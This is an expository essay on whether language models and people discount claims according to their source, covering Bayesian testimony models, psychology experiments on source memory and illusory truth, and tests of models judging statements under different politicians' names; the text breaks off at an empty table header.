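# Whether language models weigh a claim by who said it, when reading and when learning

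## What it takes to weigh a claim by its speaker

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large collection of text, to continue a passage with likely words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of the text that these models learn from consists of claims made by newspapers, ministries, companies and strangers on forums. A person reading a claim can use what they know about its source (the person, outlet or institution it comes from) to decide how much to believe it. Whether language models do the same is two questions, one about text that a model is given as input and one about text that it is trained on, which can change the model itself.

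Suppose an estate agent writes in a brochure that a flat is quiet at night. A buyer who knows that agents earn commission will give this little weight, but will give more to the same claim from the downstairs tenant, who has nothing to sell. Believing a claim less because of who makes it is called discounting. To discount the agent's claim, the buyer has to know something about the agent's position, interests and record (the agent's known views, for short), recall it unprompted while reading the brochure, and let it change what they believe about the flat. A buyer can have some of these abilities without the others. They may be able to explain how agents oversell but not think of it while reading the brochure, or they may think of it and still expect the flat to be quiet.

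A language model, too, can have knowledge about a speaker without using it to weigh the speaker's claims. Here, a model "believes" a claim if its later answers treat the claim as true. If a model correctly describes a tobacco company's interests when a user asks about them, that shows it has the knowledge, but not whether the knowledge affects what it comes to believe from the company's reports.

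### A rule for testimony

Probability theory supplies a standard for how far a speaker's word should move a listener. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' rule to the problem. Write h for the claim and e for the event that this particular speaker asserts it. Then

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / [P(e | h) P(h) + P(e | not h) P(not h)]

P(h) is the listener's belief in the claim before hearing the statement. P(e | h) is the probability that the speaker would say this if it were true, and P(e | not h) is the probability that the speaker would say it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is P(e | h) divided by P(e | not h), and the odds after hearing the statement are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

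Suppose a listener thinks a new drug has a 50% chance of working. The company's spokesperson, whose job is to praise the drug, would do so with probability 0.98 if it works and 0.90 if it does not. An independent statistician would report success with probability 0.90 if it works and 0.10 if it does not.

| Statement | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, afterwards |
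|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson praises the drug | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Statistician reports success | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Spokesperson admits failure | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Statistician reports failure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10% |

The spokesperson's praise is almost worthless as evidence, but their admission that the drug failed is strong evidence. The listener expects praise with probability 0.94, and the beliefs they might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the 50% they started from (0.94 × 52.1% + 0.06 × 16.7% = 50%). A statement that is nearly always made can therefore shift belief only slightly, while a rare one can shift it a lot. The admission does so because it is five times as likely if the drug failed as if it worked. If the spokesperson said "it failed" 2% of the time whether or not the drug worked, the admission would be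 rare but tell the listener nothing.

That factor of five depends on two small probabilities that no listener can estimate well. If the chance of a mistaken admission rises from 0.02 to 0.05, belief falls to 33%. When the speaker is human, listeners estimate these probabilities mostly by guessing at the speaker's motives, a process psychologists have also modelled formally.

A listener may also be unsure how reliable the source is. Hahn and colleagues show that averaging over the possibilities gives just another likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a source always reports the truth and a 40% chance that it flips a coin. It will then assert a true claim with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, a ratio of 4. One report therefore moves a listener from even odds to 80%, and doubt about the source keeps it from moving them further,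 however impressive its contents.

People judge claims in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which, for instance, Dave says a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". Ratings rose with the better source and with the larger number of experiments, and having both raised them by more than the two separate effects added together, as a rule that multiplies would predict.

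### What a claim reveals about its source

In practice, hearing a claim changes the listener's trust in the source as well as their belief in the claim, though the discussion so far has held that trust fixed. When someone announces that the Earth is flat, listeners mainly learn something about the speaker. The coin-flipping source above, a version of a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, illustrates this. If a listener starts with 60% trust in the source and hears a claim they thought only 5% likely, their belief in the claim rises to 17%, but their trust in the source drops to 13%. If they had thought the claim 90% likely beforehand, their trust would have risen to 73%.

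Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge a claim by its source and also judge the source by the claim. Participants rated claims from a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some claims were unexpected, such as "one of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", and others were expected, such as the advice to drink a lot. On a scale from 0 to 10, expected claims raised the source's rated reliability by about 0.45 and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. Belief in the claims rose by 1.84 after a reliable source and fell by 0.72 after an unreliable one. The fall is hard to explain with the coin-flip model, in which the worst a source can be is uninformative. At least some participants treated an unreliable source's claim as evidence that the claim was false, which corresponds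 to a likelihood ratio below 1.

Judging a source by its claims works only if the listener already knows something about the subject. If the listener in the coin-flipper example starts with 50% belief in the claim, the report leaves trust in the source at 60%, because a claim that is as likely to be true as false gives no evidence about whether the source is reliable. If the source then repeats the claim, trust rises to 75% and belief in the claim to 87.5%, because a coin-flipper would have contradicted itself half the time. Nobody has checked the claim, and a source that was consistently wrong would gain just as much trust.

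Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the listener infers a source's expertise and intentions while also trying to work out the truth. The listener needs some shared knowledge to start from. A listener who knows whether broccoli is healthy can use what a stranger says about broccoli to decide how far to trust the stranger on avocados. Without such knowledge, the listener can only wait and see which claims turn out true. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, use simulations to compare that strategy with judging sources by how well their claims fit one's expectations. A language model in training is poorly placed to wait and see, because it can check text only against more text.

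### What training asks of a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the actual token becomes a little more probable. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss:

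L = −Σ log p(token k | all tokens before k)

with the sum running over every token of every training text. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a sentence is true.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers get from this to an assistant. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict books, news articles, code and forum threads. Developers then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. For an assistant, these include dialogues between a user and a helpful character. Developers do reward accuracy at this stage, but only in the assistant's answers, not in the documents the model learned from. When the finished model is in use, it continues the text of the user's prompt, and its weights don't change. Anything in the prompt is "in context".

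Knowing who is speaking helps a model do well on an objective of this kind. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that training directly on the probability of what people actually said next improved predictions of their replies, while rewarding a model for scoring well with an automated judge worked much less well.

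In the drug example, knowing whether the drug works helps a predictor much more with the statistician's verdict than with the spokesperson's. The loss is measured in bits, one bit being the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. On the spokesperson's verdict, a predictor that has no idea whether the drug works loses 0.327 bits on average, and one that knows loses 0.305, a difference of 0.022 bits. On the statistician's verdict the difference is 0.53 bits, about 24 times as much. Next-token training rewards knowledge of the facts to the extent that the people who wrote the text were tracking them, so it rewards that knowledge very little when the text is a press release.

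In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets. The articles didn't name their authors, but a small neural network trained on them learned to distinguish the three types. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of its output fitted that type's beliefs. The network learned what each type of author would write without learning which propositions were true.

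Weighing claims by speaker is easier in real text, because reliable authors resemble one another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give the example of the CDC, the US public health agency, and InfoWars, a conspiracy site, which disagree about the safety of COVID vaccines. They argue that a model can tell truth from falsehood without any truth labels if truthful sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. To support this, they trained small networks on arithmetic from several made-up authors. When one group of authors was right about every operation, they could tell from the network's internal state whether its next answer would be true. This was much harder when each author was right about different operations.

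*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why training would favour such a distinction. If false statements tend to appear together, detecting one helps to predict the next. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is a rough proxy for false claims, since a reporter may mention an event in order to deny that it happened. In the paper's toy model, the "true" answer is defined as the one that is frequent in the training data, so a falsehood that many sources repeat would count as true.

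### Reading a text and learning from it

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares two routes by which a document can reach a model. In context, the model computes a temporary memory from the document and uses it to answer. Finetuning instead writes the document into the weights, and the model later answers without the document in its prompt. The same document can affect the model very differently depending on the route.

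In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-line descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". They then asked it which name matched a description. When all the descriptions were in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. The finetuning texts always put the tested celebrities' names before their descriptions, but presented a second group in both orders. After finetuning, the model scored near zero, well below chance, because it kept choosing names from the second group, which it had seen after descriptions in training. The gap between prompting and finetuning narrowed when the facts belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, and it closed when the researchers had the model write out inferences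 from the texts and added these to the training data. But *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) still lists one-way recall among the limits of knowledge stored in weights.

Weighing a source depends on this kind of connection between documents. For example, one document identifies who funds an institute, and another reports what the institute found. The two can appear together in a prompt, but in training they may be millions of documents apart, with each making its own small change to the weights.

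A model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it when it is needed. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models the capitals of fictional countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Two models learned the facts almost perfectly in that wording, but given the list entry "- Capital of X:", one produced the capital 0.0% of the time and the other 97.7%. The only difference was that the second had earlier been trained on several ways of asking about other countries. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments on six models in which putting an irrelevant passage before a question made the models stop giving a learned answer in over 60% of cases. If models can fail in this way to give the name of a film's director, they can also fail to recall that an op-ed's author works for the industry it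 defends, a fact the op-ed gives no cue to recall.

Discounting during training raises a further difficulty. Suppose a model trains on a thousand press releases that praise the drug. Its weights can change to encode either that the drug works or that this company praises its drug. Both changes make the next press release more probable, so the loss differs little between them, even though only a gullible reader would conclude that the drug works. A model that already predicts the praise has some protection. If it gives the verdict a probability of 0.94, the loss on the verdict is only 0.09 bits, which leaves little for training to correct.

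This resembles discounting except when the source is both unreliable and surprising. A crank's claim is improbable, so it produces a large loss and a large update to the weights, even when the crank would have said it whether or not it was true, so that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The loss measures how unexpected a statement was, but a Bayesian listener needs to know how much more likely the statement would be if it were true than if it were false. A model could still learn the difference from its training data, and there is evidence that training can teach a model to trust one source over another.

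## How people use, and lose, what they know of a source

Human readers, like models in training, get most of what they know about the world from other people's claims. They can very quickly relate a sentence to its speaker, but often they pay little attention to the source. When they do discount a claim, the effect on their beliefs often wears off.

### Hearing who is speaking

*The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message* (Van Berkum, van den Brink and colleagues, 2008) examined how soon listeners take a speaker into account. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 young Dutch people as they listened to sentences in 21 voices. In 160 of the sentences, a single word could clash with the voice. For example, a remark about having a large tattoo sounded odd in an upper-class accent, and one about drinking wine before bed sounded odd from a small child. The words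 before the critical one suited either speaker. Each listener heard half of these sentences in a fitting voice and half in an unfitting one, mixed in with other material, and was asked only to understand them.

The researchers looked for a change in the N400, a dip in voltage that peaks roughly 400 to 550 milliseconds after a spoken word begins. Every content word produces one, and it is larger when the word makes little sense in its sentence, as in "Dutch trains are sour and blue". On an older view of comprehension, listeners first work out what a sentence means alone and only then consider who said it. If so, a clash between what is said and who says it should produce a later response, and perhaps a different kind of response.

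Words that clashed with the speaker's voice produced a larger N400, by 0.66 microvolts on average over the back of the head. The difference was already reliable between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the word began. The critical words lasted 522 milliseconds on average, so listeners were relating them to the speaker before hearing them in full. The response had the same distribution over the scalp as the response to nonsense words, which suggests that a single process handles both.

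Nonsense words had about four times as large an effect as the mismatches between speaker and message, at 2.71 microvolts. Van Berkum and colleagues attribute this partly to their materials. Most of the mismatches went against a stereotype but were possible, and a second group of listeners rated them 3.5 for strangeness on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.6 for the nonsense. An earlier experiment by Lattner and Friederici had found no early N400 when men and women said things typical of the other sex. Each speaker in that study said something untypical 17 or 18 times, and Van Berkum and colleagues suspect that listeners got used to the speakers. If so, an hour or less of listening can replace a stereotype with knowledge of an individual, though neither experiment tested this.

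The N400 measures surprise more than belief. It also grows when a word makes sense but is hard to predict, which makes it related to the loss in language-model training. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether the speaker really had a tattoo, and a listener can be surprised by a remark and still believe it. The experiment does show that people can use what they know about a speaker to understand a sentence without stopping to think.

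### Reading with the author in mind

Readers of a written claim usually have to look for its author, because there is no voice to identify them. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) compared how eight historians and eight able high-school students read the same eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the skirmish that opened the American Revolutionary War in 1775. The documents contradicted one another, and included a letter, eyewitness accounts, a diary entry, a passage from a school textbook and an excerpt from a novel. The participants thought aloud as they read, then ranked the documents by trustworthiness.

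In a 1992 article for the American Historical Association, Wineburg reported that the historians largely agreed in their rankings, with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with only 0.14 among the students. All eight historians, but no students, gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted losing control of his troops. An officer has little reason to admit this unless it happened, so his diary is the same kind of evidence as the drug company spokesperson's admission that the drug had failed.

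The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. Its claim that the colonial farmers "stood their ground" contradicts the first-hand accounts from both sides, and its vocabulary favours the colonists, calling them farmers at first and "patriots" by the end. Three students ranked the textbook at or near the top. One of them, who had perfect grades and knew more history than the others, thought it was "just reporting the facts".

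The historians also looked first at a new document's attribution at almost every opportunity. Most students read from the first word to the last and treated the attribution as one more piece of information when they came to it.

Knowledge of the Revolution doesn't explain this. Four of the historians worked on other subjects, and they averaged 35% on a quiz that Wineburg took from a school textbook. One of them, a medievalist, still read a letter from a colonial leader to Benjamin Franklin as an attempt to win over opinion in England by blaming the government and sparing the king. The historians shared a habit of asking who had written a text and what for, and a general idea of how far to trust diaries, novels and textbooks. The students had some of that general knowledge too, and one remarked that the details in the novel were going to be "off", but they did not always use it.

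Wineburg suspects that school reading is partly to blame, because textbooks seldom show any sign of having an author. He cites the discourse analyst Avon Crismore, who found that historians' writing often includes words such as "perhaps" and "suggest", which are rare in most textbooks. Wineburg's study had 16 readers, who differed in age and education as well as profession, so it can't show where the historians' habit came from. But it is good evidence that the habit is separate from knowing the facts, and that clever, well-informed readers can lack it.

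### When sources contradict each other

Readers without a historian's training do look at sources under certain conditions. Braasch, Rouet and colleagues (2012), in *Readers' use of source information in text comprehension*, identified one such condition, disagreement between two sources. They tracked the eye movements of French undergraduates reading two-sentence news stories. In an example from *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* (Braasch and Bråten, 2017), an art critic reports that the audience cheered a new show at the Paris opera, and a lighting technician claims that half the audience went home before the interval. In the consistent version, the critic reports that the audience booed.

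After reaching a contradiction, readers looked back at the words naming the critic and the technician more often, and for longer, than in the consistent version. They also mentioned more sources when summarising the story and better recalled who had said what. The contradictory version used the phrase "On the contrary" where the consistent one used "In addition", which alone might have drawn attention to the speakers. But in a second experiment, readers remembered the sources of contradictory claims better even without these phrases, whatever goal the researchers gave them for reading.

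Braasch and Bråten explain the effect in two steps. First, each sentence automatically brings back related material from memory, accurate or not. Then, if the sentence contradicts this material, the reader has to work to reconcile them, for example by attributing the two claims to different people and asking what each person knows or wants. If the text names no sources, readers tend to resolve the conflict in worse ways, such as hedging or distorting one of the statements, or inventing a causal link between the two.

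The effect also occurs outside two-sentence stories. Braasch and Bråten describe a study by Kammerer and Gerjets in which German high-school students read five web pages about L-carnitine, a supplement sold to athletes. Some students read four pages that said it improved performance and one that said it did not, while others read five positive pages. When the students wrote a recommendation afterward, those who had read the dissenting page referred to more of their sources.

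If disagreement is what prompts readers to check sources, they will have little reason to check a set of false claims that all agree. The students who read five favourable pages about L-carnitine had little reason to check, whether or not it worked. These experiments measured attention to sources and memory for them, not how much readers discounted a claim because of its source. A reader may remember that the technician reported the walkout and still be just as inclined to believe it.

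Simply showing readers the source of a claim has had mixed effects on whether they believe it. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies of this. Dias and colleagues found that making the names of news outlets more or less visible beside headlines had no significant effect on how true people thought the headlines were. Participants seem to have judged mostly by whether the content sounded plausible. In a field experiment by Aslett and colleagues, badges showing how credible a news site was did not change belief in claims from low-quality sites. But Kim and colleagues found that readers believed headlines less when a label gave the outlet a poor reputation. Ecker and colleagues suggest that a badge next to a headline has to compete with the headline for attention, and that it gives the reader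 only an abstract rating and no particular reason for distrust.

### What stays in memory

A reader can discount a claim later only if they have kept some link between the claim and its source. Braasch and Bråten describe four ways a reader might store what they have read in several texts, following a scheme that Britt and colleagues proposed in 1999. The reader might keep each text separate. They might merge the contents into one account and drop the sources, which Britt and colleagues call a "mush model". They might attach a source to every statement, though few people could sustain the effort. Good readers, in this scheme, build one combined account of the subject and link its parts to records of who wrote what and who disagrees with whom. Braasch and Bråten add that readers make more of these links for disputed claims than for claims on which the sources agree.

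The student in Wineburg's study who expected the novel's details to be wrong later merged his sources in this way. By the last document he had forgotten his reservations, and his understanding of the battle included parts of the novel. One of the historians nearly made the same mistake. He remembered reading that the colonists had lined up in "regular order" but not where he had read it, so he looked back through the documents and found that it came from the novelist Howard Fast. He laughed and said, "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!" He caught the mistake because he noticed that he couldn't place the detail and still had the documents in front of him to check. Readers rarely have the documents at hand when they recall something they read last year.

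Marcia Johnson and colleagues' source-monitoring framework, a widely used theory of how people judge where their memories come from, helps explain such lapses. In Braasch and Bråten's summary, people work out where a remembered claim came from using whatever else they recall with it, and they can get the source wrong or fail to identify it even when they remember the claim clearly. How much they recall depends on how much effort they put into linking the claim to its source while reading. A reader who never paid attention to the source may be unable to recall anything about it later, even with effort.

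### Learning too late that a source is unreliable

People often learn about a source's interests only after reading its claim. Ecker and colleagues tested whether they can then discount the claim. In their first experiment, 292 people in the United States each read five invented news articles. In one, a researcher called Alana Rivett says that Cendexyl, a drug for low blood pressure, also relieves menopause symptoms. Some participants then read a gynaecologist's objection that this was false, others read the gynaecologist's objection that the company behind Cendexyl funded Rivett's research, and a third group read both. After a one-minute puzzle, participants answered questions that showed how far they relied on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover Cendexyl for menopause.

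Reliance averaged 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10 when an article left the claim unchallenged and 4.11 when the article didn't include it. Disclosing the conflict of interest lowered reliance to 5.17, removing about 62% of the claim's effect. Correcting the claim lowered it to 4.62, removing about 82%. Doing both lowered it to 4.17, almost the level for articles without the claim. But all of the objections also told readers to disregard what the source had said, so some of the 62% may come from readers following that instruction rather than inferring anything about the source's interests.

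In their second experiment, with 564 participants, Ecker and colleagues varied whether the source was an individual, such as Dr Rivett, or an invented media outlet, such as a magazine. They also compared two grounds for distrust, a conflict of interest and a history of false claims. This time the accusations were not attributed to anyone. Besides reliance on the claim, they measured trust in the source and belief in new claims on related subjects. All scores are again out of 10, averaged over articles on four topics.

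| Measure | Source | Unchallenged | Conflict of interest | Poor track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the claim | Person | 6.63 | 5.09 | 4.71 |
| Reliance on the claim | Media outlet | 6.71 | 5.18 | 5.30 |
| Trust in the source | Person | 6.56 | 4.26 | 3.59 |
| Trust in the source | Media outlet | 6.48 | 4.64 | 4.48 |
| Belief in new claims | Person | 5.86 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| Belief in new claims | Media outlet | 5.89 | 4.70 | 4.63 |

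For articles without the false claim, reliance was 3.90 in the group with individual sources and 4.28 in the group with media sources. So between 30% and 44% of the claim's effect remained after readers learned that its source was suspect. Some of this remaining belief may be reasonable, because industry funding doesn't make everything a researcher says worthless, and a magazine that has often been wrong is still sometimes right. The effect should have disappeared entirely only if readers had come to see the source as no more informative than a coin flip, with a likelihood ratio of 1. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining belief was reasonable.

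The table also shows that in all four cases, trust in the source fell by more than reliance on what it had already said, which is harder to defend. A bad track record lowered trust in individual sources by 2.97 points on average, but lowered reliance on their claims by only 1.92 points. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but people seem to have revised their opinion of the source more thoroughly than the beliefs they had taken from it.

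Distrust did carry over to new claims, for instance that another drug would help with polycystic ovary syndrome. This is close to what cross-referencing would require, but participants had a lot of help that someone who sees Dr Rivett's name in a newspaper weeks later would not have. They had just been reminded of the article and of who had spoken in it, and the question named the source and asked how far they would believe the claim if that source made it.

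People also discount a source's claims for some faults but not others. Ecker and colleagues cite experiments by Barnes and colleagues on misleading claims by a scientist. Revealing a conflict of interest or past fabrication of data reduced belief in the claims as much as challenging the claims directly. Saying the scientist was sloppy or had a degree from a university with low standards had no effect. Under Bayes' rule, sloppiness should also reduce belief, because a careless scientist is more likely to report an effect that isn't there, which lowers the likelihood ratio just as a dishonest motive does.

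### How a discount fades

Participants in both of Ecker and colleagues' experiments answered within minutes of reading. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts, but they say it may well be short-lived because it depends on memory for the source.

A message that people discount at first can regain its influence later, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* gives the usual explanation. A person reads something persuasive and then learns of a reason not to believe it, such as a warning label. At first the two come to mind together. As the connection between them weakens, the person remembers the message without the reason for doubting it and treats it as true again. The paper studied warnings on fake news, which helped only briefly.

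An experiment on fact-checking shows that the fading can be large and is easy to misread. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, different groups rated their belief in false claims either immediately or after a delay. People who had not come across the claims gave them an average rating of 4.29.

| What participants had read | Belief at once | Belief after a delay |
|---|---|---|
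| The false claim | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The false claim and a fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| The fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |

Belief in the corrected claims doubled, from 1.92 to 3.82. But belief also rose by 1.18 among people who had seen no correction, so forgetting the correction can't account for the whole rise. The gap between corrected and uncorrected claims is a better measure, and it shrank from 1.96 to 1.24, which means the correction kept nearly two-thirds of its effect. The benefit shrank much more among people who had read only the fact-check. Their belief began 1.92 points below that of people who had read nothing and ended 0.30 below, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

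A fact-check gives people a reason to think a claim is false, while discrediting its source only removes a reason to think it is true. Discounting a claim because of its source may therefore not last as well as the corrections did in this experiment, because people who forget who made the claim no longer have a reason to discount it, while people who remember that it is wrong don't need to know where it came from.

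Whether people learn about a source before or after reading its claim may matter as much as how much time has passed since. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers one explanation. As people read, they build a mental picture of the events described, known as a situation model. If they know from the start that an informant is unreliable, they can allow for this as they build the picture, perhaps by leaving the informant's version out. If they find out afterwards, they store the informant's unreliability as a separate memory, linked only temporarily to the finished picture. Both groups should discount the claim if asked straight away, but once the link has decayed, only those who knew in advance should still do so. To test this, the researchers told participants about the informants' credibility either early or late, then had them do sums, fill in questionnaires and read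 *The Great Gatsby* until 45 minutes had passed. Earlier research had suggested that this was long enough for the immediate influence of a source's credibility to disappear.

On this account, a discount lasts when it shaped what the person originally learned. If a warning arrives later, the person has to remember it separately and recall it when it is needed.

### Familiar falsehoods

People can come to believe a claim even after forgetting its source, because they tend to believe statements they have met before. Psychologists call this tendency the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of true and false statements and later judge the truth of a longer list that includes them. They are more likely to call the repeated statements true, even though repetition adds no evidence. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. According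 to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice this ease more readily than its cause, so they take the ease as a sign of truth.

Forgetting the source may also contribute to the effect of repetition. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes a "source dissociation" account, in which people remember a statement but forget that they read it in the first part of an experiment. They may then suppose that they heard it somewhere more credible. If so, repetition should become more persuasive as time passes and people forget the source. If the effect depended only on ease of processing, it should be strongest soon after the first reading.

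*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they concerned well-known facts. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses the data, describes one of the experiments. In it, 39 participants were given 176 statements, half of them true and half false, and saw half of the statements twice. Half concerned facts that most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and the rest concerned obscure matters, such as Billy the Kid's surname.

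There are two ways in which this could happen, and Fazio and colleagues wrote both down as models. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the fact they need, F the probability that a feeling of familiarity leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they accept a false statement is

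(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If familiarity comes first, and they search their memory only when a statement doesn't feel familiar, the chance is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The two formulas give the same answer for obscure facts, where K is zero, but different answers when people know the subject well. Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and F is zero for a new statement and 0.2 for a repeated one. Both models predict that people will accept a new falsehood 5% of the time. For a repeated falsehood, the model that puts knowledge first predicts 6%, and the one that puts familiarity first predicts 24%.

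Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the model in which familiarity comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It points out that no data could separate the values of F and G in the original version of the rival model. The paper corrects this flaw and also allows for the likelihood that a false statement is a poorer reminder of the relevant fact than a true one. With these changes, the two models fitted the existing data about equally well. The paper then reports two new experiments, with 324 participants in all, that included falsehoods so implausible that nearly everyone should recognise them as false. The models' predictions differ most for such statements, and the results supported the model in which knowledge comes first.

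The disagreement is unresolved. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites several studies in which repetition also raised belief in highly implausible statements, and others in which the effect was still present after a month. But in both models, repetition can raise belief whenever a person has the relevant knowledge and fails to retrieve it. The models differ on whether it can also do so in people who would have retrieved the knowledge if they had tried.

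Some people seem to use what they know more than others do. In two experiments in *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017), older adults relied on their knowledge when they read repeated statements that contradicted it. But repetition has also increased belief in climate-sceptical claims, even among people who endorsed climate science and presumably had some idea of the kind of source such claims come from.

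Most of this research concerns statements with no source, judged soon after reading. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* sorted 361 measurements of the effect by the time between reading and judging, and only 41 had a gap of more than a week. In 40 measurements, when participants first read a statement, they received some sign that it was false. Psychologists have rarely measured how people judge whether a dubious claim is true after hearing it from a dubious source several times over a year.

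People sometimes cross-reference while learning, in the sense of recalling what they know of a source and letting it change what they come to believe, but they don't do so routinely. When a voice reveals who is speaking, listeners relate the sentence to the speaker within a fraction of a second. Readers usually relate a text to its source only if they have been trained to or happen to notice a contradiction. If people didn't have the source in mind when they formed a belief, discounting the claim later depends on remembering the source, which they tend to forget sooner than the claim.

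## Models judging a statement by its named speaker

Researchers can test whether a language model uses the information it has about a speaker by showing it the same statement under different names and comparing its judgments. Any difference comes from the name, but whether it is reasonable depends on what information the model has about the speaker and how that bears on the statement. In the experiments below, the statement and speaker appear together in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember where the claim came from, which is what human readers find hardest.

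### What models know about politicians

Models have known roughly where politicians stand for some years. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two US senators at a time and asked which was more conservative. They went through all 5,151 pairs three times and turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each senator a score s, and the probability that ChatGPT picks senator A over senator B is

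e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B)]

with the scores chosen to fit the answers as well as possible.

The scale had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, a measure that political scientists compute from senators' votes. Much of this correlation comes from separating Democrats from Republicans, which was easy because the prompt named the parties. But the correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone. The model also captured senators' positions on single issues. It ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator overall but put him in the middle of the Democrats on gun control, and it placed the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski among the Democrats on abortion.

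This is partly knowledge of reputations. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues that such scores reflect how people perceive politicians much more than what politicians do. A roughly accurate reputation is still useful for deciding how much to discount a speaker's claims.

Newer tests show that this knowledge is less exact than a high correlation suggests. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea. The correct answers came from a database in which trained coders had recorded how much of each party's manifesto dealt with each issue. The models correctly identified which of four parties put most emphasis on an issue 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22.2%. When they had to place one party on a four-step scale from "not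 a stated priority" to "core priority", they were right only 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by always giving the lowest answer. They scored 95.6% when the prompt contained the correct values, so they were able to use the scale.

The test measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not which side they took. Even so, a listener deciding how much to discount a party's praise for a welfare programme needs to know more than the order of the parties. The order is enough to tell which of two parties is more likely to praise the programme, but the listener also needs some idea of how likely each was to do so.

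Models have also had uneven results when tested on political parties' positions. *Polistemics* (2026) summarises several tests based on the questionnaires voters fill in to find out which party they agree with. Models often gave parties' official positions correctly, but were more accurate for some parties than others. Chatbots and other systems that look up documents before answering gave answers that differed from the official positions by 25% to 54%.

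### The same post under three names

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested both a model's knowledge of three politicians and its use of their names. Pedro Sánchez leads Spain's main centre-left party, Alberto Núñez Feijóo its main centre-right party and Santiago Abascal its main radical-right party. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, named the correct party every time and typically placed the leaders at 3, 8 and 9 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). It never claimed to recognise the invented names that the researchers included as a check.

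The researchers then took 1,075 of the leaders' posts on X and replaced the names of the leaders and their parties with placeholders. They showed the model each post with no author and under each leader's name. The model played 791 invented people, using descriptions of their lives and values, and chose whether each person would support a post (+1), reject it (−1) or stay neutral (0). The table shows how much each name changed the average score.

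| Invented people | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
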